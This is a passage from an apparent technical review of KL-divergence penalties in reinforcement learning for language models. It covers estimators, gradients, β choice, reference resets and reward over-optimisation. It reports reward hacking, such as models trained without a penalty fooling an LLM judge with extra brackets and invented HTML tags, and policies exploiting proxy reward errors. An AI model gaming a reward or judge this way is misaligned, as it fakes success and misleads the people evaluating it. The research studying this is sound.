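At β = 0.1, Z is 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77. A response at the 77th percentile keeps its reference probability, and the best response becomes about ten times as likely. The optimum diverges from the reference by 1.3 nats on every prompt, so this reward acts as a separate KL budget for each prompt. The method ignores the size of reward differences, and developers must generate reference responses beforehand to estimate the quantiles. On LeetCode programming problems, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average pass rate on the test cases from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with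 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used a cruder substitute for β log Z, the average reward of the sampled responses. Their default is the policy that generated the latest batch, as in a trust region. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be a poor approximation. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and β is 0.05, the average reward is 0.10 but β log Z is 0.88. The exact target policy would then answer correctly almost every time, while the policy after one update with the average reward would do so about 90% of the time. Even with unlimited data, the substitution changes the solution, because it has the same effect as adding a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which grows faster than KL when probabilities change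 a lot.

The slower update is more stable. Suppose we estimate Z for a wrong answer from 15 other answers to the same question. If one of them is correct, the regression target is to make the wrong answer about 32 million times less likely. If none is, which happens a fifth of the time, the target is to leave it unchanged. With the average reward, the target in the first case is to make the wrong answer only about 4 times less likely. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics, the version that estimated Z was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β. The version with the average reward scored 19.6% on two years of AIME competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter model and 44.0% with a 30-billion-parameter one, while GRPO scored 13.8% and 32.2%. GSPO, a more stable variant of GRPO, also scored 44.0% with the larger model.

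*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) puts these regressions into one framework, KLPO. In agent training, tasks can take so long that the data come from an older copy of the model. The usual correction is importance sampling, but the weights can become extreme, and clipping them biases the update. KLPO instead uses the policy that generated the data, μ, as the default, so the old probability enters only through log(π/μ) and the regression needs no importance weights.

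To remove the normaliser, Zhang treats it as an unknown constant c and chooses the value that minimises the average squared error, a step known as profiling. This gives

c = E_μ[r] + β KL(μ||π)

When π reaches the tilted policy, c equals β log Z. In the two-token example with the reference model as μ, the average reward is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.177 nats, so c is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.177 = 0.139, which matches β log Z. After c is profiled out, the loss is proportional to the variance of r − β log(π/μ) over the sampled responses, which is zero when π is the tilted policy. The Kimi method keeps the average reward in c but omits the divergence term.

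With two responses, the variance depends only on the difference between them, which gives REBEL. Zhang also recovers SPPO, which replaces the reward with the rate at which a response beats others. SPPO's exact update is KLPO with the true normaliser, and its practical version fixes the normaliser at 1/2. With a single response, the variance is always zero and the model learns nothing, which is a problem when each attempt at a task takes a lot of time or compute.

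Zhang solves this by applying the regression to single tokens. The signal is a token's advantage, the amount by which it raises the average final reward if μ generates all later tokens. Advantages average to zero under μ, so c is β times the divergence between two next-token distributions, which can be calculated, or estimated from a few extra tokens. Zhang proves that one complete response per prompt then gives an unbiased gradient without a value network, even when tools return random results.

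However, the target is no longer the tilted policy for whole responses. It uses the same average rewards as Controlled Decoding, and in the two-token example it gives B a probability of 0.23. The advantage is that, unlike the whole-response formula, it doesn't require changing the odds of a random tool's output. These results are theoretical, and Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work. Like any trust region, the moving default also doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

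## Estimating and setting the penalty in training

The KL divergence for a prompt is an average over every response the model could write. There are too many to enumerate, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses they have already sampled to measure the reward. Some common estimates are accurate but push the model in the wrong direction.

### Three estimators

Suppose the policy has just written a token. Let ρ be the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman, who co-invented PPO, described three estimates of the divergence:

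k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

In the two-token example, the reference model starts a response with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The optimal policy starts with B 32% of the time, and the exact divergence of this first token is 0.179 nats. The three estimates are:

| Estimator | If the token is A | If the token is B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
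| k1 | −0.28 | 1.16 | 0.179 | 0.67 |
| k2 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.29 |
| k3 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.179 | 0.20 |

k1 is the definition of the divergence without the averaging, so it is unbiased, which means correct on average. It is also noisy and can be negative. k3 adds ρ − 1, which averages to zero under the policy and tends to be high when k1 is low, so much of the noise cancels. k2 is a third too high here and becomes accurate only when the two models are close.

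k3 isn't always the less noisy choice. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that its variance can be unbounded. If the reference model uses a token half the time and the policy has cut it to once in 10,000, then ρ is 5,000 on the rare occasions when the token appears.

At each position, both models compute probabilities for every possible next token, but k1 uses only those of the token that the policy chose. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and add these up along the sampled response, which statisticians call Rao–Blackwellisation. The resulting estimate is still unbiased, by the chain rule, and its variance is never higher than that of k1.

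For whole responses in the two-token example, k1 is −0.28 or 1.72, with a standard deviation of 0.90. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 0.18 for responses that start with A and 0.51 for those that start with B, with a standard deviation of 0.15. It therefore reaches the same precision with about 1/35 as many responses. Amini and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 models trained to write positive film reviews. It made training more stable across runs, and the resulting models more often had the highest reward for their divergence.

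Storing the probabilities of a whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) therefore calculate the divergence exactly for the k most probable tokens and estimate the rest from one sampled token, which keeps both the estimate and its gradient unbiased.

Developers can also clip each response's log-ratio to the range [−τ, τ]. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that a smaller τ tightens the bound on sampling error but adds a bias that more data does not remove. Minimising their bound gives a rule for how many responses to clip. At 95% confidence with eight responses per prompt, the rule clips about 13% of responses when there are 1,000 prompts and 4% when there are 10,000.

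The rule minimises a worst-case bound on the error, and the actual error may be far from that bound. Clipping also weakens the penalty where the policy has drifted furthest from the reference. At τ = 5, a policy that always writes a response with a reference probability of one in a billion receives the same penalty as if that probability were one in 148.

### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

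Training also has to know how the divergence changes when the model's weights change. This is its gradient, written ∇. Applying the product rule to the sum of π log(π/π0) gives

∇KL = E_π[ log(π/π0) ∇log π ] + E_π[ ∇log π ]

The last term equals the sum of ∇π over all outcomes, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

A program can put the penalty in one of two places. If it subtracts the estimate from the reward, it treats the estimate as a fixed number for each response, and the algorithm adjusts the response's log-probability in proportion to that number. With k1, this gives the first term above, which is the whole gradient. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. trained their models this way, using PPO.

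The program can also add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. The reference model's probabilities don't depend on the weights, so the derivative of k1 is ∇log π, which is zero on average. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but doesn't penalize moving away from the reference model, however large β is.

The two-token example confirms this. Let p be the probability of B, which is 0.32. The divergence of the first token rises by 1.43 nats per unit of p. With k1 in the loss, sampling B contributes 1/p to the gradient with respect to p, and sampling A contributes −1/(1 − p). Weighted by their probabilities, these terms become 1 and −1, so the expected gradient is zero.

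GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model in 2024, puts k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove that for a single choice this produces the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π0||π). In the example, the slope is 1.00 instead of 1.43. The expected gradient comes entirely from the ρ − 1 term, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by a constant leaves the divergence estimate unbiased but multiplies the expected gradient by the same constant. In small test problems, Tang and Munos found that training with k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum rather than the tilted policy.

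k2 has the opposite property. Its value is biased, but its derivative is log(π/π0) ∇log π, which averages to the correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. It also notes that k2's gradient becomes biased if an older copy of the policy wrote the responses, though generally less so than the gradients of k1 and k3.

For whole responses, a loss applied to each token separately is incomplete even with k2, because it omits the later divergence that a token leads to. In the example, counting this divergence would raise the slope by 0.33, to 1.76. Standard implementations with k1 in the reward account for it.

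k3 has a different problem when applied to whole sequences, because ρ is then a product over all the tokens and can become enormous. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies language models that refine a whole text over several passes. Training had severe gradient spikes with k3 in the loss but was steady with k2.

### Four combinations in practice

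In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In these runs the current policy wrote all the responses, each at most 1,024 tokens long. They tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology.

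| Estimator and place | Slope for the first token (correct value 1.43) | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 1.43 | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | 0.43 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 1.00 | Stable, with lower scores |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen's training was more stable, and its stable runs scored about the same as runs with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient.

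The collapse with k3 in the reward also has a mathematical explanation. The expected gradient in this case is that of the usual KL minus that of the forward KL, and subtracting the forward KL rewards the policy for abandoning outputs the reference model produces. In the example, the penalty at first pulls B back towards its reference probability, but once B's probability passes about 0.73, the penalty pushes it higher. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance.

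At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher in mathematics and 19% higher in the sciences, in relative terms, with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. Another test used the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct for k3 as well (0.43 + 1.00 = 1.43). Both the k1 and k3 versions scored higher than k3 in the loss alone.

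Large training runs are often asynchronous, so a slightly outdated copy of the model generates the responses while the main copy trains. All four combinations then have biased gradients. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 with β at 0.005, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training was unstable when there was no penalty, when k1 was in the loss, and when k3 was in the reward. It was stable with k3 in the loss and with k1 in the reward, and k1 in the reward again scored higher in the final tests.

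Unlike Shah and colleagues, Zhang and Ba recommend a token-by-token loss for reasoning models, because a penalty in the reward penalizes each token for the divergence of all later tokens. They found this unhelpful when the reasoning is long and the reward reliable. The two results are compatible. Shah and colleagues' token-by-token loss used k3, which has the gradient of the forward KL, whereas Zhang and Ba use an estimator with the correct gradient at each token. Shah and colleagues' responses were also short. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the sum of all later log-ratios is mostly noise for any one token, but leaving that sum out changes the optimum, as it did in the two-token example.

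### Choosing β

Published values of β differ widely. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT. DeepSeek used 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1-Zero, a reasoning model it released in 2025. Smaller values gave higher scores in Shah and colleagues' two stable combinations.

These numbers are hard to compare because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, which GRPO changes for every prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 1% of the time. A β of 0.04 therefore acts like 0.02 in the first case and 0.004 in the second, so the penalty is weakest on the hardest and easiest problems. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation.

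Ziegler and colleagues' controller instead adjusts β to reach a target divergence. After each batch, it calculates the measured divergence's percentage error relative to the target, limits this error to ±20%, and changes β by a tenth of that percentage. If the target is 6 nats and the measurement is 9, the 50% error is reduced to 20% and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 batches to double, so one noisy estimate can't move it far. The later InstructGPT and GRPO use a fixed β again.

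### Resetting the reference model

With a fixed reference model, the reward eventually stops rising. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, saw this while training models to solve mathematics problems and check their own answers. They explain it with a bound:

E_π[r] ≤ KL(π||π0) + log E_0[exp(r)]

This follows from the one-step problem with β = 1, where no policy's reward minus penalty can exceed log Z. Pan and colleagues conclude that the reward can't keep rising once the divergence stops growing. But their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound allows any reward once the divergence reaches 1 nat. A simpler explanation is that near the tilted policy, any increase in reward raises the penalty by at least as much.

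Their remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which resets the divergence to zero. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, had already used such resets to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward. As with a trust region, if each of k rounds reaches its exact optimum, the result is the tilted policy for β/k, so resets should have the same effect as a smaller β.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this prediction on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for true human preferences, and a smaller one trained on its judgements supplied the proxy reward. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model at β = 0.3, resetting the reference every 200 steps, and compared this run with one at β = 0.06 without resets. Five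 rounds at 0.3 have the same exact optimum as one run at 0.06. The proxy rewards were indeed similar at the corresponding point in training, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed β matched the resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds helped, but less than resetting.

In their explanation, the reward rises quickly early in each round, and the gradients are large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. The proxy reward model also predicted the true preferences better there. The next round starts from this region, and the new reference keeps the policy near it, which a smaller β toward the original model would not do. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between true reward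 and divergence, as this account predicts. However, the supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, an assumption that doesn't hold for text.

The benefit also depends on the task. The table shows how often each model's responses beat reference responses, first for summaries and then for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions:

| Task and model | Fixed reference | With resets |
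|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four summary experiments and made little difference or did some harm elsewhere. There is therefore good evidence that the β/k prediction fails for summaries, but resets aren't reliably better than a tuned fixed penalty.

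Zhang and Ba instead update the reference continuously. After every step, its weights become η times their old values plus 1 − η times the policy's, where η is slightly below 1. Their equations show that the gap between the policy and the reference becomes unstable if the product of the learning rate, β and the largest curvature of the divergence exceeds 1 + η. The equations also imply that under a constant push from the reward, the policy never stops moving, as with a trust region.

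Combined with their estimator, the moving reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of mathematics problems, from 50.8% under GRPO to 53.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on the HotpotQA benchmark. These figures don't separate the effect of the reference from that of the estimator.

### Training without a penalty

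When a program checks the answers, the reward is much harder to exploit, and many developers see little reason to stay close to the original model. GRPO originally included the penalty, and DeepSeek's R1 kept it. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops it to let the model explore further and to save memory. (Without the penalty, training doesn't need a reference model.) Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

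Ackermann and colleagues compared both choices on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the answers. In the other, a small language model saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
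| Qwen2.5 1.5B, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, language-model judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, language-model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and hardly affected the larger one's. The larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when it was trained with the judge and no penalty. Unpenalised models had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs, so a smaller value might have lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy less. Even so, the results support dropping the penalty only where the checker is reliable.

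Stability is a separate reason to keep the penalty. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs. When they used fresh responses from the current policy, the run without a penalty did best, but their asynchronous runs needed the penalty.

A third argument for the penalty is that it might stop a model from forgetting what it could do before. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT got worse at some language tasks despite the penalty, which is a reason not to rely on it for this. Shah and colleagues' science tests provide another. If staying close to the original model protected knowledge outside mathematics, a larger β should have helped on these tests, but it lowered the science scores as well.

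Models can also get worse at parts of the subject they are being trained on. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH without a penalty, accuracy rose in all five difficulty groups for the first 250 steps. Between steps 250 and 1,000 it fell in four of them, for example from 39.0% to 37.6% in the second-hardest, and rose only in the easiest. They didn't run this test with a KL penalty.

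*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied problems that a model had once answered correctly in every attempt. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so these problems stop contributing to the reward gradient, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. In 269 of 1,275 later reviews (21%), the model got some attempts wrong.

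Some of that may be chance. If each review used eight attempts, the paper's default, a problem that the model had a constant 97% chance of solving would show at least one failure in 22% of reviews. Qin and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from the same checkpoint, they reviewed the same problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. Longer delays left retention further below the level achieved with immediate review. Using about 2% of the training prompts for such reviews raised the average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.1.

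A KL penalty doesn't depend on differences in reward, so it would act on these problems even when every attempt is correct. But it would pull the model towards the original reference, which may never have been able to solve them. A fixed reference can at best protect skills the model had before training, and only on the kinds of prompt used in training. To protect newly learned skills, the reference would need to have them too, as it does after a reset.

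## What the penalty does when the reward is wrong

The usual argument for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate for responses like the reference model's, because it was trained on people's judgments of such responses. A policy with a low divergence from the reference model still writes mostly responses of this kind, so raising its proxy reward should raise the true reward too.

The penalty does not always prevent errors in the reward model from doing harm. A reward model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about rare responses, and a policy can make some of those responses far more common while staying close to the default policy overall. Even modest errors can lead to a policy with lower true reward if they favour bad responses.

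Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example in which all of this happens. In a version with convenient numbers, the reference model writes a decent response (true reward 0.5) half the time and a useless one (reward 0) almost all the rest of the time. Two other responses each turn up once in 2,000 samples. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is useless. If people compare 1,000 pairs of responses, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response ever appears. The data then can't show which is which, and the reward model may have them the wrong way round. If it does, the tilted policy performs like this:

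| β | KL from reference (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 7.12 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The reward model correctly scores 99.9% of what the reference model writes, yet the true reward rises, peaks and ends up far below where it started. These are exact optima, so the training algorithm did not cause the decline. A developer could not find the peak from the first three columns alone.

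### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring such a curve with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold reward.

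They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

Here a describes the initial rise and b the later decline, and both are fitted to the data. The peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, but they settled on the best-of-n formula using only values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

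Larger proxies made the decline less steep, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, so even the first step of the argument fails for them. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, much as stopping the training early would. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as the theory of the tilted policy predicts, but didn't measurably improve the gold reward, so the gap between the two grew. Gao and colleagues warn that this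 result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO, the algorithm they used, also limits each update even without the penalty.

If the result holds generally, β sets a stopping point but does not make the reward more reliable. A good stopping point can still make a large difference. In a chat experiment in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the original policy scored 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8.

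The divergence is a poor predictor of that point. Reinforcement learning diverged by far more nats than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. Even within reinforcement learning, Ackermann and colleagues showed with reference resets that policies with the same divergence can have different true rewards.

### How far the data allow a policy to go

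Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

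where p is the fraction of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. The limit from K is the square-root curve again. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), a larger budget buys nothing.

The useful budget grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the budget from 7.1 nats to 13.3 and the largest possible gain by 37%.

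Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured the highest gold reward that each proxy could produce on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The peak clearly grows slowly with M, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

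They selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train any policies. In their model, an ideal proxy predicts the true reward correctly on average for any policy, so the true reward levels off as the budget grows and never falls. The model can therefore explain why gains run out, but the decline from over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues saw must come from faults in real reward models.

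### Does a low divergence keep the reward accurate?

Tang and colleagues prove a bound on how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. If the prompts stay the same and the training responses came from the reference model, the average error under the new policy is at most

(root-mean-square error in training) × √( 1 + χ²(π||π0) )

The χ² divergence is the average of π/π0 under π, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it increases much less when a rare response becomes common.

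A low KL divergence doesn't by itself keep the reward model accurate. Suppose the reference model writes a particular response once in a billion times, and the new policy writes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the factor in the bound is 316. If the reward model overrates that response by 100 points and is right about everything else, its root-mean-square error in training is 0.003, while the average proxy reward under the new policy is too high by 1 point.

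It does help if very large errors are rare enough. Let X be the error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. The one-step problem limits it in the same way as it limits the reward. For any positive number t,

E_π[X] ≤ KL(π||π0)/t + (1/t) log E_0[exp(tX)]

Aouad and colleagues use this inequality to derive their limit from K. If X is normally distributed under the reference model, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the best choice of t gives an upper limit of s√(2 KL) on the rise in average error. At 0.01 nats, the average error can rise by at most 0.14 standard deviations. At 10 nats, the divergence that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for their sentiment task, it can rise by up to 4.5 standard deviations, so the guarantee holds but is weak at the divergences developers use.

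### Heavy-tailed errors

The inequality gives no limit if the average of exp(tX) is infinite for every t, as it is for heavy-tailed distributions, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its divergence from that model is arbitrarily small.

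For example, suppose the chance that the proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t². To raise the average, a policy can make all responses above some threshold more likely by the same factor:

| Threshold | Chance under the reference | Chance under the policy | Increase in average proxy reward | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | At least about 10 | 0.0105 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | At least about 10 | 0.00015 | 100 |
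| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0000001 | At least about 1,000 | 0.000003 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, the policy gains as much reward as in the first with about a seventieth of the divergence, because it shifts probability to rarer responses with more extreme rewards. In the third row, it gains a hundred times as much reward with even less divergence. No choice of β prevents this. In the one-step problem, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no upper limit and there is no best policy.

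If the true reward has a light tail, the inequality above applies to it, so any gain in true reward must shrink to zero as the divergence does. The policy then ends up with a very large proxy reward but is no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The theorem carries over to language models because they can produce any reweighting of the reference model's responses. Kwa and colleagues find the same problem without a KL penalty, using a filter that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the average true reward back to that of the reference model.

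However, the theorem only shows that such policies exist. Training may not find them, because a model that learns from its own samples is unlikely to come across a response it writes once in 100 million attempts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the tilted policy's average true reward grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, the true reward and the error both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit.

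The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. If the two are independent under the default policy, the tilted policy reweights them separately, because the exponential of a sum is a product, and the error does not affect how much the true reward rises. If both are also normal, with standard deviations of 1 for the true reward and 2 for the error, the mean true reward rises by 1/β and the mean proxy reward by 5/β. Four fifths of the apparent gain is error, but the mean true reward never falls.

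Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for texts that Starling overrates, but a policy that wrote the best one they found 1% of the time would diverge from the default policy by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They didn't search every possible text, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its errors are light-tailed too.

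If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed errors probably didn't cause the fall in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward. Gao and colleagues suggest this could happen if longer answers are always better in the training data. The reward model may then learn that length is good in itself and keep rewarding it after answers become tediously long.

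It takes surprisingly little dependence to undo the reassuring theorem. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is then correct on average at every level of true reward. But as the threshold on the proxy rises, almost every response that passes is a mediocre one with a large error. The average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, because responses near the top of the middle range pass more easily.)

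A model with a finite context can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But that maximum may be too high to help. If the rewards in the table stopped at 100 million, the first two rows would hardly change. A developer can set a much lower maximum by clipping the reward, but this can introduce its own error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent trained on clipped rewards would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

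### Chi-squared penalties

Since the χ² divergence determines how far a reward model's accuracy carries over, Huang and colleagues propose penalising it. If the penalty is β/2 times χ², the best policy is

π(x) = π0(x) max{ 0, 1 + (r(x) − λ)/β }

where λ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now rises in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially, so a single overrated response can't take over so easily.

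In the example with the two rare responses, this penalty gives a true reward of 0.499 at its best, compared with 0.47 for KL. It is also much less sensitive to β. At β = 0.05, where the policy with the KL penalty had collapsed to 0.02, the χ² penalty gives 0.497, and β has to fall to about 0.001 before the true reward drops to 0.37. (The two penalties have different units, so equal values of β aren't equally strict.)

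The drawback of the χ² penalty is that it holds back rare responses whether they are good or bad. If the reward model had been right about the excellent response, the policy would have earned 0.98 under the KL penalty at β = 0.05 but only 0.50 under the χ² penalty.

Huang and colleagues build the idea into DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π0) in the DPO loss with π/π0 + log(π/π0), a one-line code change. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which they keep because a pure χ² penalty can set a probability to exactly zero, where the rearrangement behind DPO stops working.

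With enough comparisons, χPO provably performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, a guarantee that DPO lacks. The proof assumes that the network can represent the optimum and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound also contains a factor of e²ᴿ, where R is the range of the true reward. When R is 5, this factor is about 22,000, so the bound is little help in estimating how much data a developer would need. There is also no known way to find the best β from the data.

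In Laidlaw and colleagues' chat experiment, the true reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, a small difference. The reward varied less with χ², with a standard deviation over five runs of 0.07, compared with 0.27 for KL.

In the heavy-tail table, the χ² divergence doesn't shrink when the policy shifts to rarer responses, and it grows with the square of the gain. This protection fails if the chance that the reward exceeds t falls only as 1/t^1.5, because a policy can then make the χ² divergence for a given gain as small as it likes too.

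### Penalising unusual situations

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the default policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

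Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The chain rule for KL divergence implies that, with a discount factor of γ, the divergence between two occupancy measures can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the average divergence per action, or 100 times for γ = 0.99.

They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations that the original policy encounters. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

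gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

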